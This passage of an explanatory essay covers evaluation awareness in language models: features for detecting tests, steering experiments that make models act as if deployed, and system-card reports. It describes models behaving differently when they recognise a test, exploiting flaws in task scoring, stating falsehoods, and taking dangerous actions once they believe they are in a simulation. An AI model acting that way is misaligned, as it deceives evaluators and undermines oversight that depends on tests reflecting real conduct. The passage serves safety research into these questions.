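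Whether a feature represents being tested or suspicious content affects how we should interpret honeypot results. Suppose a feature becomes active whenever a message looks fraudulent, and makes the model more careful. It would be active in many honeypots, and suppressing it would cause misbehaviour. But it would also be active when a real criminal sent a fraudulent message, so the honeypot result wouldn't necessarily overstate the model's safety. The result would be misleading only if the feature were less active in equally dangerous real situations. We could check this by comparing its activity in tests and real cases matched for harm and suspiciousness, if there were enough comparable real cases.

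One experiment avoids the confusion with harm by training a model to change a harmless habit during tests. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model partly on documents saying that it used Python type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. Type hints are notes in code that state what kind of data a variable holds. A steering vector then made the model act during an evaluation as if it were deployed. Type hints have no moral content, so this result would be hard to explain if the vector represented ethics. The experiment shows that steering can work when a model behaves differently in tests, but not that other models have learned to do so.

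Treating all evaluations as one concept can also hide important differences. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* compared two sets of prompts that both described an evaluation, one saying that a program would grade the answer and the other that a person would. Steering Qwen3.6 27B along the difference vector changed how often it acted violently, stated falsehoods or exploited flaws in how a task was scored. The paper also computed separate directions for the grader (machine or human) and the standard (correctness or quality). These had cosines of 0.45 and 0.46 with the difference vector, so that vector mixed the two ideas.

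Recognising a test doesn't always go with better behaviour, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from a network that translates activations into written descriptions. In some conversations, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test without saying so, and it behaved well. In others, they indicated that it had recognised a fake environment and a test of whether it would refuse, yet it complied. Most of these conversations came from an early version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is. The descriptions also can't establish that recognising the test caused the good or bad behaviour.

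A model that concludes its surroundings are fake may have less reason to avoid harm. Anthropic measured how often models took dangerous actions after becoming convinced that they were in a simulation, and found that Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5. If a model misbehaves because it believes a test is fake, the test can overstate the risk in real use. But a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation could act the same way and cause real harm.
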